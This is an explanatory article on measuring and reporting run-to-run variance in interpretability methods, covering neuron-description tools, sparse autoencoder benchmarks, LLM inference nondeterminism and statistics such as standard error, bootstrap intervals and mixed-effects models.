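# Reproducibility and variance reporting for non-deterministic interpretability methods

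## How an interpretability method can give different answers

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network works internally, such as which inputs activate a given neuron and what that neuron adds to the output. Many of its methods involve chance, for example by sampling images, training a second network from a random starting point, or using a language model to write the explanation. Running the whole method again can therefore give a different answer about the same network. In this field, reproducibility is the extent to which answers agree when someone repeats the work, and variance reporting means publishing how much they differ along with the answer.

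### Describe-and-Dissect, step by step

Describe-and-Dissect generates a short English description of what a single neuron in an image-recognition network responds to. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) built it in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. Newer models have since surpassed the ones it uses, but it is easy to see where chance enters the method.

The method starts from a probing dataset, the images shown to the network to see what activates a neuron. Bai and colleagues mostly used the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, together with Broden, a collection in which people have labelled individual pixels. The program adds crops of the regions that activate the neuron most and keeps the images with the highest average activation. This step involves no randomness, so the same network and images always give the same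 selection.

BLIP, an image-captioning model, then writes a caption for each selected image, one word at a time. It can be set to choose the most likely word every time, which makes the caption repeatable, or to draw each word at random according to its probability.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model that runs on OpenAI's servers, shortens each caption and then proposes five candidate concepts of one to five words, each meant to cover most of the captions. In one of the prompt's worked examples, captions about a red tractor, a red dress and a red Camaro lead to "red-themed scenes". This step is random because the model normally samples its words.

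Next, Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into pictures, generates ten pictures for each of the five concepts. Each picture starts from random noise, so even if two runs arrive at the same concepts, they will test them on different pictures.

In the last step, the network under study processes the fifty pictures, and the program ranks them by how strongly they activate the neuron. For each concept, it squares the ranks of the five best-ranked pictures and averages the squares. The concept with the lowest average receives a multiplier of 4, the next 3, and so on down to 0. The program multiplies this number by the similarity between the concept's pictures and the images that originally activated the neuron, which it computes with CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable vectors. The concept with the highest product becomes the label. This step adds no randomness, but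 small random differences in the earlier steps can change a concept's multiplier by a whole point. If the top two concepts are nearly tied, a new set of pictures can swap their multipliers, and the one now in second place would need an image similarity a third higher than its rival's to win.

Bai and colleagues labelled the neurons of a network for satellite images and removed those whose concept no other neuron shared. This rule removed 58.98 per cent of the neurons in the fourth layer in one experiment and 50.78 per cent in another. They attributed the difference to slight variations in GPT's text between runs, which change how similar the labels are. The percentages for the first three layers were identical in both experiments, and those for the fifth layer differed by 0.19 percentage points. Two runs are too few to estimate a typical spread, but they show that a change in wording can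 affect which neurons are removed.

Older methods for the same job contain no random draw. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, describe how Network Dissection, a method from 2017, works through the labelled pixels of Broden. For each neuron *k* it marks the image regions where the activation is in that neuron's top 0.5 per cent. It then compares these regions, *M*, with the regions *L* that people labelled as showing a concept *c*:

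IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

The sums run over all images. If the overlap exceeds 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector of that concept. CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng's method, needs no labelled pixels. It computes the similarity of every probing image to every entry in a list of concepts, usually the 20,000 most common English words, and picks the word whose similarities across the images best match the neuron's activations. Both methods compare fixed numbers, so they give the same label each time if the network, images and concept list stay the same.

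CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection are stable, but neither can return a phrase that is missing from its list. When Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate descriptions of neurons in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15 out of 5, CLIP-Dissect 3.67 and Network Dissection 3.14. The comparison may favour Describe-and-Dissect because raters judged every description against the ten most activating images as that method selects them, and Bai and colleagues advise caution with such comparisons. Still, a researcher may have good reason to accept a random method such as Describe-and-Dissect and measure its variation.

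### Attributions, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a word or a patch of pixels, a number for its influence on one output. Testing every combination of parts would usually take too long, so many programs estimate these numbers from a random sample of combinations. The estimates can therefore differ between runs.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, also called features. Researchers turned to SAEs because many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. Training starts from random weights, so two runs can produce different features.

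A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers commonly look for one by altering components while the network processes a sample of prompts, then keeping the components that affect the output. They may keep different components if they use a different sample.

### Five sources of variation

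All of these methods fit one expression:

*y* = *f*(*M*, *D*, *s*, *r*)

Here *y* is the reported output, *M* the model under study, *D* the data, *s* the settings (a prompt, a threshold, the number of images) and *r* the random draws. Settings change only when someone changes them. Runs with the same settings can still differ in five ways, which arise from *M*, *D*, *r* and the machine that computes *f*.

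| Source of variation | Where it sits in the expression | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Draws inside the method | *r* | The noise from which Stable Diffusion starts a picture |
| Sample of data | *D* | A new set of prompts for a circuit search |
| Training of an auxiliary model | *r*, during an earlier training | The random starting weights of an SAE |
| Training of the model under study | *M* | Two copies of ResNet-50 from different seeds |
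| Software, hardware and hosted services | The computation of *f* | A busier server or another type of processor |

Separating the sources of randomness matters because repeating a run shows only the variation from the sources that are redrawn. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE and then uses a language model to describe each of its features ten times. The ten descriptions show how much the wording varies, but not whether a second SAE would contain the same features. Randomness from training an auxiliary model is easy to overlook because most users download the trained model, which behaves the same way every time they load it.

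Whether to retrain the model under study depends on the claim. Researchers need a second network if they claim that image classifiers in general develop a certain kind of neuron, but not if they only want to know what neuron 312 does in one particular network.

### Why a language model can answer differently at temperature zero

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible token *i* a score *z*, and a setting called temperature, *T*, governs how the scores become probabilities:

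*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*(*i*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*(*j*)/*T*)

The sum runs over all tokens *j*. As *T* approaches zero, almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, and in practice setting *T* to zero makes programs always choose that token. The same prompt should then always produce the same text.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested whether language models give repeatable results under settings meant to make them deterministic. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on eight multiple-choice tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They ran each of the eighty combinations ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 per cent between the best and worst runs, and no model had repeatable accuracy on every task.

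The texts varied more than the answers. On the logical deduction task with worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6 per cent of the questions but produced identical text for only 36.8 per cent. On college mathematics the figures were 50 per cent and zero. Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs tended to be less stable. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The figures for text are probably more relevant to interpretability, since a neuron description is free text with no option letter to extract. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes variation in a model's calls from variation in the process that uses them. This distinction is useful because a change of wording does little harm if it doesn't affect the reported label or score.

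Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause of the variation because they did not control the services. When they ran the smaller Llama-3-8B on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs repeated exactly, which suggested that the variation came from how companies serve the models.

Thinking Machines Lab's post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how the same calculation can give different results. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The post's code adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results, although the true sum is zero.

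A language-model server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The number of other people using the service at that moment therefore affects the rounding in one user's answer, although the user can neither see nor set that number. Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the source of variation in language-model inference. It rejects the common explanation that the parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU) finish, and so add their numbers, in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives the same result to the last bit, and the computation that produces a token normally contains no operation whose order depends on which thread finishes first.

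Such rounding differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens that have almost the same score. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) documents such reversals across twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with the model always taking the top token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises the effect at a common low-precision number format: accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, varied by up to 9 per cent, and output length by up to 9,000 tokens. Storing numbers with more digits reduced the problem considerably.

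Engineers can also remove the dependence on batch size by making the software add numbers in the same order for every batch. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's page on the Thinking Machines work, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 distinct outputs before such a change and all matched after it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. However, the batch-invariant code from Thinking Machines still gives different results on different GPU architectures, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*.

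These remedies help people who run a model themselves. With a hosted service, the provider can also update the model without changing its name. A researcher who repeats a description run six months later may therefore be using a different language model without knowing it, and no seed or temperature setting would reveal the change.

### What a fixed seed does

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed repeats the same draws if nothing else changes. Fixing the seed is good practice for finding errors and letting others check a computation, but it also hides variation. Suppose Describe-and-Dissect would label a neuron "red objects" with sixty seeds out of a hundred and "sports cars" with the other forty. A paper that uses a single seed reports one of these labels, and everyone who reruns the code with that seed gets the same one. These results agree because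 they repeat a single draw, and only runs with other seeds would reveal the second label.

A seed also controls only some of the randomness in training. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (MLSys 2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues separated the randomness that a seed controls (starting weights, data order and random changes to the images) from the randomness of the software and hardware. They trained networks with both kinds, with only one kind and with neither, usually ten times per condition, but five times for the ImageNet models, which needed more compute.

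With a fixed seed and non-deterministic software, ResNet-50 reached 76.60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 points between training runs. Although accuracy barely varied, two such networks disagreed on average on 14.68 per cent of the test images. Varying the seeds and making the software deterministic gave almost the same disagreement, 14.89 per cent, so removing only one kind of randomness did little to make the networks agree.

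Results for parts of the data also varied more than the totals. For the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, the accuracy on the most variable class had a standard deviation 23 times that of the overall accuracy. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Zhuang and colleagues found that the accuracy for older people varied up to 3.3 times as much as the overall accuracy, and the rate of missed positives for men varied up to 4.6 times as much as the overall rate. Both groups had few positive examples in the training data. Interpretability papers often report an average over hundreds of neurons, and that average could similarly stay steady while many individual labels change.

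Full determinism would have removed this variation, but the extra GPU time it required depended heavily on the network and the processor. Zhuang and colleagues measured deterministic GPU times ranging from 101 per cent of the usual time for MobileNet to 746 per cent for a network with large filters on an older GPU.

### Repeatability, robustness, reliability and validity

Zhuang and colleagues point out that "reproducible" can mean that the code runs, that the numbers are statistically similar, or that a method still outperforms competing methods in a new setting. Using narrower terms avoids this confusion.

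A method is repeatable if runs with the same model, data and settings agree. The two pruning figures for the satellite network, 58.98 and 50.78 per cent, differ, so the result was not repeatable.

Robustness is agreement between runs that deliberately differ in a choice such as the dataset or the prompt. A deterministic method can still lack robustness. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced ImageNet with the small images of CIFAR-100 as the probing dataset for CLIP-Dissect, the similarity between its labels and the correct class names fell from 0.79 to 0.73, where 1 means identical.

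Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are across repeated runs or specified changes, such as a new rater. Bai and colleagues examined a dataset in which three people had each described the same neurons. They kept only neurons for which at least two descriptions were similar, but the average similarity between descriptions of the same neuron was still only 0.788. Using the single word "depictions" to describe every neuron scored 0.786 against the same human descriptions. Human annotations this inconsistent are a poor standard for ranking methods, and Bai and colleagues decided not to use them that way.

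A measurement is valid if it captures what it is said to capture. A neuron label is said to name what the neuron detects, and this can be checked in the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. Oikarinen and Weng did this for a scene-recognition network, using the 267 classes whose names were available as labels. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58.05 per cent of the neurons and Network Dissection for 43.82 per cent. Rerunning either method would reproduce its wrong labels as consistently as its right ones. Researchers most want to explain neurons in the hidden layers, but those neurons have no known correct labels to check against.

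## Planning repeated runs and averaging numerical results

A researcher can measure how much a method's results differ between runs without knowing whether any of them is correct. Most of the work is planning, in this order:

1. State the claim in one sentence, including what it is about: one neuron, one SAE, a way of training SAEs, or language models in general.
2. List the changes that the claim should survive, such as a new seed, a new sample of prompts or a new network.
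3. Vary those things between runs and hold everything else fixed.
4. Choose the number of runs before seeing the results.
5. Compute the mean and the spread, and name the measure of spread.

The claim determines most of the design, as these examples show.

| Claim | What changes between runs | What stays fixed | What counts as one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 312 of this network responds to red objects | Draws inside the description method | Network, images, settings | One description |
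| SAE A scores higher than SAE B | Draws inside the scoring program | Both SAEs | One scoring of each SAE |
| Training method A gives better SAEs than method B | Training seed and scoring draws | Language model, settings | One trained and scored SAE |
| A tool found in one language model works in others | The language models | The procedure | One model |

If a researcher changes the seed and the dataset together, the results show the total spread but not how much each change contributed. The total may be enough for the claim being made. To find out which source contributes more, the researcher has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

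### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a language model to explain SAE features in English. To score an explanation, they had another language model write ten sentences from it and measured the share that activated the feature above half its highest recorded value. They repeated the training with four seeds on one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. Each seed drew new training features, but all four runs were scored on the same 100 features, which were not used in training. The average scores were 41.8, 41.9, 40.7 and 39.8 per cent.

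The mean *m* of *n* scores is their sum divided by *n*, here 41.05. The standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of a single run from the mean:

SD = √( Σ(*x* − *m*)² / (*n* − 1) )

The four distances are 0.75, 0.85, −0.35 and −1.25. Their squares add up to 2.97. Dividing by 3 gives 0.99, and the square root of that is 0.995, which He and colleagues print as 0.99. The formula divides by *n* − 1 because scores lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of all possible runs, so dividing by *n* would underestimate the spread.

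The standard error (SE) is the uncertainty of the mean itself:

SE = SD / √*n*

The standard error here is 0.995 / 2, or 0.50. More runs reduce the standard error, but the standard deviation settles at a fixed value because individual runs still vary as much as before.

A 95 per cent confidence interval turns the standard error into a range:

*m* ± *t* × SE

The multiplier *t* comes from a standard table and depends on the degrees of freedom, which for one set of runs is *n* − 1. For four runs, *t* is 3.182, so the interval is 41.05 ± 1.58, or 39.47 to 42.63. Across many repeats of the four-run experiment, about 95 per cent of the intervals computed this way would contain the mean of all possible runs. This holds if the runs are independent and their scores roughly follow a bell curve.

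In "41.05 ± *x*", *x* could be 0.99 (the standard deviation), 0.50 (the standard error) or 1.58 (the half-width of the 95 per cent confidence interval). He et al. label their figure as a standard deviation. Without that label, a reader could mistake 0.99 for the half-width of the confidence interval and think the mean is more precise than it is.

### Coefficient of variation, Jaccard index and bootstrap

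The coefficient of variation (CV) expresses the standard deviation relative to the mean, which helps in comparing scores on different scales:

CV = SD / |*m*|

The coefficient of variation (CV) for the four scores is 2.4 per cent. The CV becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, and it makes no sense for scores whose zero point is arbitrary.

Some methods return a set, such as the components in a circuit, and sets have no mean. The Jaccard index measures how far two sets, *A* and *B*, agree:

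*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two circuit searches each keep 20 connections and share 15 of them, their union has 25 connections and their Jaccard index is 15/25, or 0.6. With more than two runs, researchers usually average the index over all pairs. Five runs give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so the ten values are not independent.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling and works for almost any statistic. A program draws *n* items with replacement from the original *n*, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the statistic. It repeats this process, usually thousands of times. The standard deviation of the recomputed values estimates the standard error, and the middle 95 per cent of them serves as a 95 per cent confidence interval.

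The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of items, so the *t* formula is safer with only four runs. Resampling the four SAEExplainer scores gives only 256 equally likely draws, and the middle 95 per cent of their means lies between 40.25 and 41.85. This interval is about half as wide as the one from the *t* formula, because resampling can never produce a score outside the original four.

### Repeating the scoring of one SAE

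In the SAEExplainer example, each run trained a new model. Rerunning the scoring program on the same model takes much less compute and shows how much of a score is noise from the test.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, with five seeds on the same published SAE. The SAE had about 65,000 features and was trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2b. He turned off the storage of intermediate results so that no run could reuse random draws from another. Because the SAE was the same in every run, all the spread in scores came from the tests.

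Four of the tests work as follows:

- **sae-probes** trains simple classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks on texts. Each classifier may use only *k* features of the SAE, and the score is its accuracy.
- **Autointerp** asks a language model to describe 1,000 features, then asks another to predict from each description which texts activate the feature.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts from a classifier that has learned a misleading cue, such as using gender to guess a profession. It removes the *N* features most associated with the cue and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns.
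- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the *N* features that matter most to a classifier for one class, and measures how much more that classifier suffers than those for other classes.

| Test | Mean | SD | CV | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
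| SCR, *N* = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, *N* = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The standard deviations in the last two rows are almost equal, but the CV of TPP is nearly four times as large because its mean is closer to zero. With *N* = 10, the mean of TPP falls to 0.025 and the CV rises to 39 per cent, although the standard deviation is only 0.010. The standard deviation is therefore more useful than the CV for comparing two SAEs on the same test, because it is in the same units as the difference between them.

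Chanin also ran autointerp with the same 1,000 features each time, so that only the language models' answers could vary. The standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, which suggests that the choice of features caused much of the spread. On a smaller SAE for the same layer, however, the standard deviation was 0.003 whether or not the features were fixed. Five runs are too few to reliably separate the effect of feature choice from that of the models' answers when the spread is this small.

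### The smallest reliable difference

The last column of the table shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

Each score has a variance, the square of its standard deviation, and when two scores are independent the variance of their difference is the sum of the two. If both SAEs are equally noisy, the difference has a variance of 2 × SD² and so a standard deviation of √2 × SD. With an exactly known SD, a 95 per cent test would multiply this by 1.96. Chanin had only estimated the SD from five runs, so he used the *t* multiplier for four degrees of freedom:

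smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × SD ≈ 3.93 × SD

On sae-probes, the gap between two SAEs must exceed 3.93 × 0.002, or about 0.008, to be evidence that one is better, so a gap of 0.005 is too small. On SCR with 500 features, the gap must exceed 0.086.

Averaging several scoring runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. With *S* runs each, the variance of the difference between the means is 2 × SD² / *S*. If the SAEs are equally noisy, the researcher can pool their runs to estimate the SD, which gives 2*S* − 2 degrees of freedom. With five runs each, that is eight degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.306:

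2.306 × √(2/5) × SD ≈ 1.46 × SD

With three runs each, the threshold is 2.27 × SD. The text of Chanin's appendix gives lower figures, about 1.6 × SD for three runs and 1.0 × SD for five, but they do not follow from the formula printed beside them. At 1.46 × SD, the threshold for TPP with 50 features falls from 0.083 to about 0.031, which is still a third of the mean score.

These thresholds apply best to the SAE used to measure the standard deviation. Chanin repeated the measurement on three other SAEs and says that the standard deviation varied by up to about a factor of two, but his tables show much larger differences for some tests. For example, the standard deviation for SCR with 500 features was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small. A researcher who needs a threshold for a new SAE should measure the standard deviation on that SAE.

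### Training the SAE again

Supporting a claim about a training method requires repeating the training as well. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, in which the first few features must also work as a smaller SAE. The variants differed only in how many smaller sizes the program drew at each training step. He trained each variant with the same three seeds, making twelve SAEs, and scored all of them on 34 measures at several points during training.

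On nine of the 34 measures, including SCR with 10 features and TPP with 10 or 20, a different variant came first at every seed. With only one training run per variant, the choice of seed would have determined which variant came first on these measures.

Nine of the 34 measures had a different winning variant at each of the three seeds. If the four variants were ranked at random, each measure would have a 0.375 probability of this result, so about 13 measures would show it by chance. Chanin therefore treats the nine as an illustration. Better evidence comes from nine other measures on which the same variant won at all three seeds, since chance would produce about two. However, many of the measures are versions of the same test, so neither count rests on 34 independent results.

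Chanin also divided the variance of each measure into shares from differences between variants, differences between training seeds of one variant, and changes from one point in training to the next. In simulations of pure noise, the share from variants exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 measures exceeded 0.20. Four of these assess how well the SAE does its basic job, such as how accurately it reconstructs the model's activations. The other three are two versions of sae-probes and one further test.

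In an older SAEBench test, which allows a classifier one feature, the variants accounted for 5 per cent of the variance and the training seeds for 71 per cent. When Chanin rescored one fixed SAE on the same test, the CV was 1.2 per cent. A score can therefore be precise for one SAE but give little information about the method used to train it. Precision also doesn't show that a test measures quality, which Chanin checked separately on artificial data with known features.

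### How many runs

Chanin calls three seeds the minimum for dividing up variance and warns that the individual shares are imprecise. The next table shows how quickly precision improves with the number of runs. It assumes independent runs with normally distributed scores and gives each value as a multiple of the observed standard deviation.

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true SD |
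|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 8.98 × SD | 0.45 to 31.9 × SD |
| 3 | ± 2.48 × SD | 0.52 to 6.28 × SD |
| 4 | ± 1.59 × SD | 0.57 to 3.73 × SD |
| 5 | ± 1.24 × SD | 0.60 to 2.87 × SD |
| 10 | ± 0.72 × SD | 0.69 to 1.83 × SD |
| 20 | ± 0.47 × SD | 0.76 to 1.46 × SD |

Going from two runs to five narrows the confidence interval for the mean to about a seventh of its width, while going from ten to twenty narrows it by only a third. Five runs are therefore a reasonable start when each takes a lot of compute. The estimate of the spread improves more slowly. After five runs, the true standard deviation could still be almost three times the observed one. A paper whose main result is about the spread, such as a claim that one method is more stable than another, needs at least twenty runs.

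A researcher who knows the smallest difference that matters can calculate how many runs are needed. Suppose five trial runs have a standard deviation of 2 points and the mean has to be accurate to within 1 point, or half a standard deviation. According to the table, that takes almost twenty runs. It is best to fix this number after the trial runs and keep to it. Adding runs one by one and stopping as soon as the result looks significant produces too many false positives, because each check is another chance for noise to cross the significance threshold.

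Reporting the mean rather than the best run also matters. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a method can appear to improve just because someone ran it more often.

### Why many runs on one model do not replace several models

Experiments with several sources of variation can be nested or crossed. In a nested design, each unit belongs to only one larger unit, as when a researcher trains three SAEs on each of four language models, each with its own seed. In a crossed design, every unit of one kind is paired with every unit of another, as when a researcher runs each of five seeds on each of four probing datasets. A crossed design lets a researcher test whether the effect of one source depends on the other, for example whether a description method is stable on photographs but not on drawings.

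In a nested design with *k* models and *n* runs on each, the uncertainty of the overall mean has two parts:

SE² = (variance between models) / *k* + (variance between runs) / (*k* × *n*)

Extra runs on the same model reduce only the error that comes from variation between runs. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between models and 5 points between runs on the same model. The mean of a hundred runs on one model has a standard error of 5 / √100, or 0.5 points, as an estimate of that model's average score, but 10.0 points as an estimate of the average over all models. Running ten models once each reduces the standard error for all models to 3.5 points. Running each of those models ten times requires ten times as many runs and reduces it only to 3.2 points.

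In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice can matter in a real experiment. They asked whether a tool found inside one language model also works in another. One of their tools is a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.

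They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's on unlabeled prompts, and used it to transfer the tool to the second model. They then computed recovery, the effect of the transferred tool as a percentage of the effect of the second model's own tool. Eleven models gave 110 ordered pairs, and the main experiments used five seeds. They excluded pairs in which the second model's own tool did not work, since there was no effect to recover.

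The pairs are not independent, because each model takes part in up to twenty. If one model is hard to steer, all the pairs in which it receives a tool will have low recovery. Armstrong and colleagues therefore computed two bootstrap intervals for each result. For one, they resampled pairs as if they were independent. For the other, they resampled models and weighted each pair by how often its two models were drawn. The intervals from resampling models were two to three times wider.

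| Tool, with a map fitted on general questions | Mean recovery | Range of the five seeds' means | Interval from resampling pairs | Interval from resampling models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 54% | 53 to 55% | 47 to 59% | 37 to 70% |
| Direction for choosing correct answers on ARC, a set of science questions | 16% | 4 to 22% | 2 to 30% | −23 to 46% |

For the ARC questions, the conclusion depends on whether the interval comes from resampling pairs or resampling models. The interval from pairs excludes zero, which would suggest that the tool carries over a little, but the one from models includes zero, so the experiment does not establish that the tool carries over at all. Armstrong and colleagues used the wider intervals throughout.

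The refusal results also show that variation across seeds can be misleading on its own. The five seed means lie within two points of each other, while average recovery ranged from 12 per cent for one receiving model to 81 per cent for another. Even the wider intervals may be too narrow, because the eleven models come from only five families and models in the same family resemble each other. Resampling whole families would account for this, but five families are very few for a bootstrap.

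In general, the unit to resample is the largest one the claim generalises over. For a claim about the features of one SAE, that unit is the feature. For a claim about a training method, it is the trained SAE, with all its features kept together. For the average Jaccard index between circuits, it is the run, not the pair of runs.

### Paired comparisons and mixed-effects models

When two methods describe the same features, some features will be easy for both and others hard for both. Comparing the methods feature by feature removes this shared variation. The variance of the difference between two scores, *a* and *b*, is

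Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 × *ρ* × SD(*a*) × SD(*b*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between them. If both standard deviations are 1, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 when the scores are unrelated and only 0.63 when the correlation is 0.8. To use this, the researcher subtracts the two scores for each feature and computes the mean and standard error of the differences. Pairing by seed number helps only if the seed gives both methods the same draws, such as the same training examples.

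He et al. used a paired bootstrap to compare their explanations with GPT-5's explanations of the same Llama-3.1-8B features. They computed the difference for each feature and resampled the features 10,000 times. Their method was 5.9 points ahead on the ten-sentence score, with an interval from 2.2 to 9.7. It was 4.7 points ahead, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.0, on a second score, which measures whether sentences written to fit the explanation activate the feature more than neutral sentences do.

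This bootstrap redraws features but not training runs, so the intervals apply to one trained explainer. The four-seed experiment allows a rough correction, although it used another language model. In that experiment, the second score had a standard deviation of 1.73 between seeds. The interval from 0.3 to 9.0 corresponds to a standard error of about 2.2, and combining the two gives √(2.2² + 1.73²), or 2.8. The interval then widens to about −0.8 to 10.2, which includes zero. The same correction leaves the ten-sentence result clearly above zero, so the evidence that SAEExplainer beats GPT-5 is stronger on that score.

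A mixed-effects model handles several such sources at once. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, recommend these models for comparing machine-learning systems. Fixed effects are things the researcher can list completely, such as the two methods under comparison. Random effects are things the researcher has only sampled, such as features, test sentences or seeds. For two explanation methods scored on the same features, the model is

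score = *β* + *γ* × *I* + *b*(feature) + *e*

Here *β* is the mean score of the older method, *I* is 1 for the new method and 0 for the older one, and *γ* is the difference in mean score between the two methods. The term *b*(feature) measures how easy a feature is for both methods, and *e* is the remaining error. A program tests the difference by fitting the model with and without *γ* and comparing how probable the observed scores are under each version.

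The random term for features serves the same purpose as pairing, but the model can also use several runs per feature without averaging them first. A researcher can add another random term for the training run, or check whether the new method helps only on certain kinds of features. The fit also estimates how much variance each source contributes. Hagmann and colleagues combine these estimates into a reliability coefficient, a form of intraclass correlation. However, a mixed-effects model cannot make up for too few runs. With three seeds, its estimate of the variance between seeds is as uncertain as the table of run numbers shows.

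Hagmann and colleagues applied the method to a news summarisation system whose published result was the best of ten runs. They retrained it and compared the best new run with the best run of the older system. The new system scored 44.41 and the older one 44.09 on a measure of word overlap. The difference had a *p*-value below 0.0001 but was only a tenth of the standard deviation of the scores. A large test set can make a very small difference statistically significant, so a report should give the size of a difference along with the test result.

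### Medians and tails

The mean and standard deviation describe results well when the results are spread evenly around the middle. If a method usually works but occasionally fails badly, the mean doesn't show the failures.

A mean can hide runs in which a method works poorly. Armstrong and colleagues added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the data for their map. Over 500 runs (100 pairs with five seeds each), the refusal direction recovered 102 per cent on average, but the 5th percentile was 89 per cent and the worst run recovered only 44 per cent.

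Part of this tail comes from how the score is calculated. Recovery is a ratio, so the same error changes it more when the denominator is small. Six of the eight weakest runs had Llama-3.2-1B as the receiving model, whose own refusal direction raises refusals by only about 50 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues reported differences in accuracy for a classifier of positive and negative film reviews, because one model's own classifier was not far above chance and a ratio would have been unstable. Researchers who use a ratio can also publish the two effects used to calculate it.

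For skewed results, the median (the middle value when the runs are sorted by result) summarises a typical run better than the mean. A low percentile and the worst run describe the risk. The worst result has to be reported with the number of runs, since more runs will usually turn up a worse one. Small experiments mostly miss rare failures. If one run in twenty fails, five independent runs will show no failures 77 per cent of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

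### When only one or two runs are affordable

Training often takes too long to repeat many times. The training times that He et al. report for their smaller models add up to roughly ten hours on one processor per seed. Chanin's longest-trained SAEs took about 12 hours each, and he trained those with a single seed.

With two runs, it is best to report both numbers, because a standard deviation from two runs can be badly wrong. The first two SAEExplainer scores, 41.8 and 41.9, have a standard deviation of 0.07, a fourteenth of the standard deviation of all four. Even the conservative *t* interval for these two runs, 41.2 to 42.5, excludes the four-run mean of 41.05.

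With one run, a researcher can still measure some of the variation:

- **Repeat the cheap steps.** Most of the SAEBench tests took Chanin between 5 and 40 minutes per SAE, so five scoring runs can cost less than training one more SAE. They show the noise of the test and leave out the variation from training.
- **Resample the items.** A bootstrap over features or prompts needs no new training and shows how much the result depends on the items in the sample.
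- **Repeat a smaller version.** Chanin's shorter training runs took about three hours each, which made three seeds per variant possible. The spread at a small scale may differ from the spread at full scale, but it gives a first idea of its size.
- **Borrow a published standard deviation.** The rule of 3.93 × SD then gives a rough threshold if the SD comes from five runs. The SCR figures for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B show that it can be wrong by a large factor on another model.

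A single run should also use a random sample. In their original run, Armstrong and colleagues took the first few film reviews on the list instead of drawing them at random, and all of these were positive. As they added reviews, the carried classifier's accuracy rose and fell in a pattern that did not appear with the four other seeds. With only the original run, they could have mistaken this accident for a property of the method.

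If none of these checks is possible, researchers have to narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. One training run is enough to claim that "this SAE scored 0.80 on sae-probes", but claiming that "this training method produces better SAEs" requires at least a second run.

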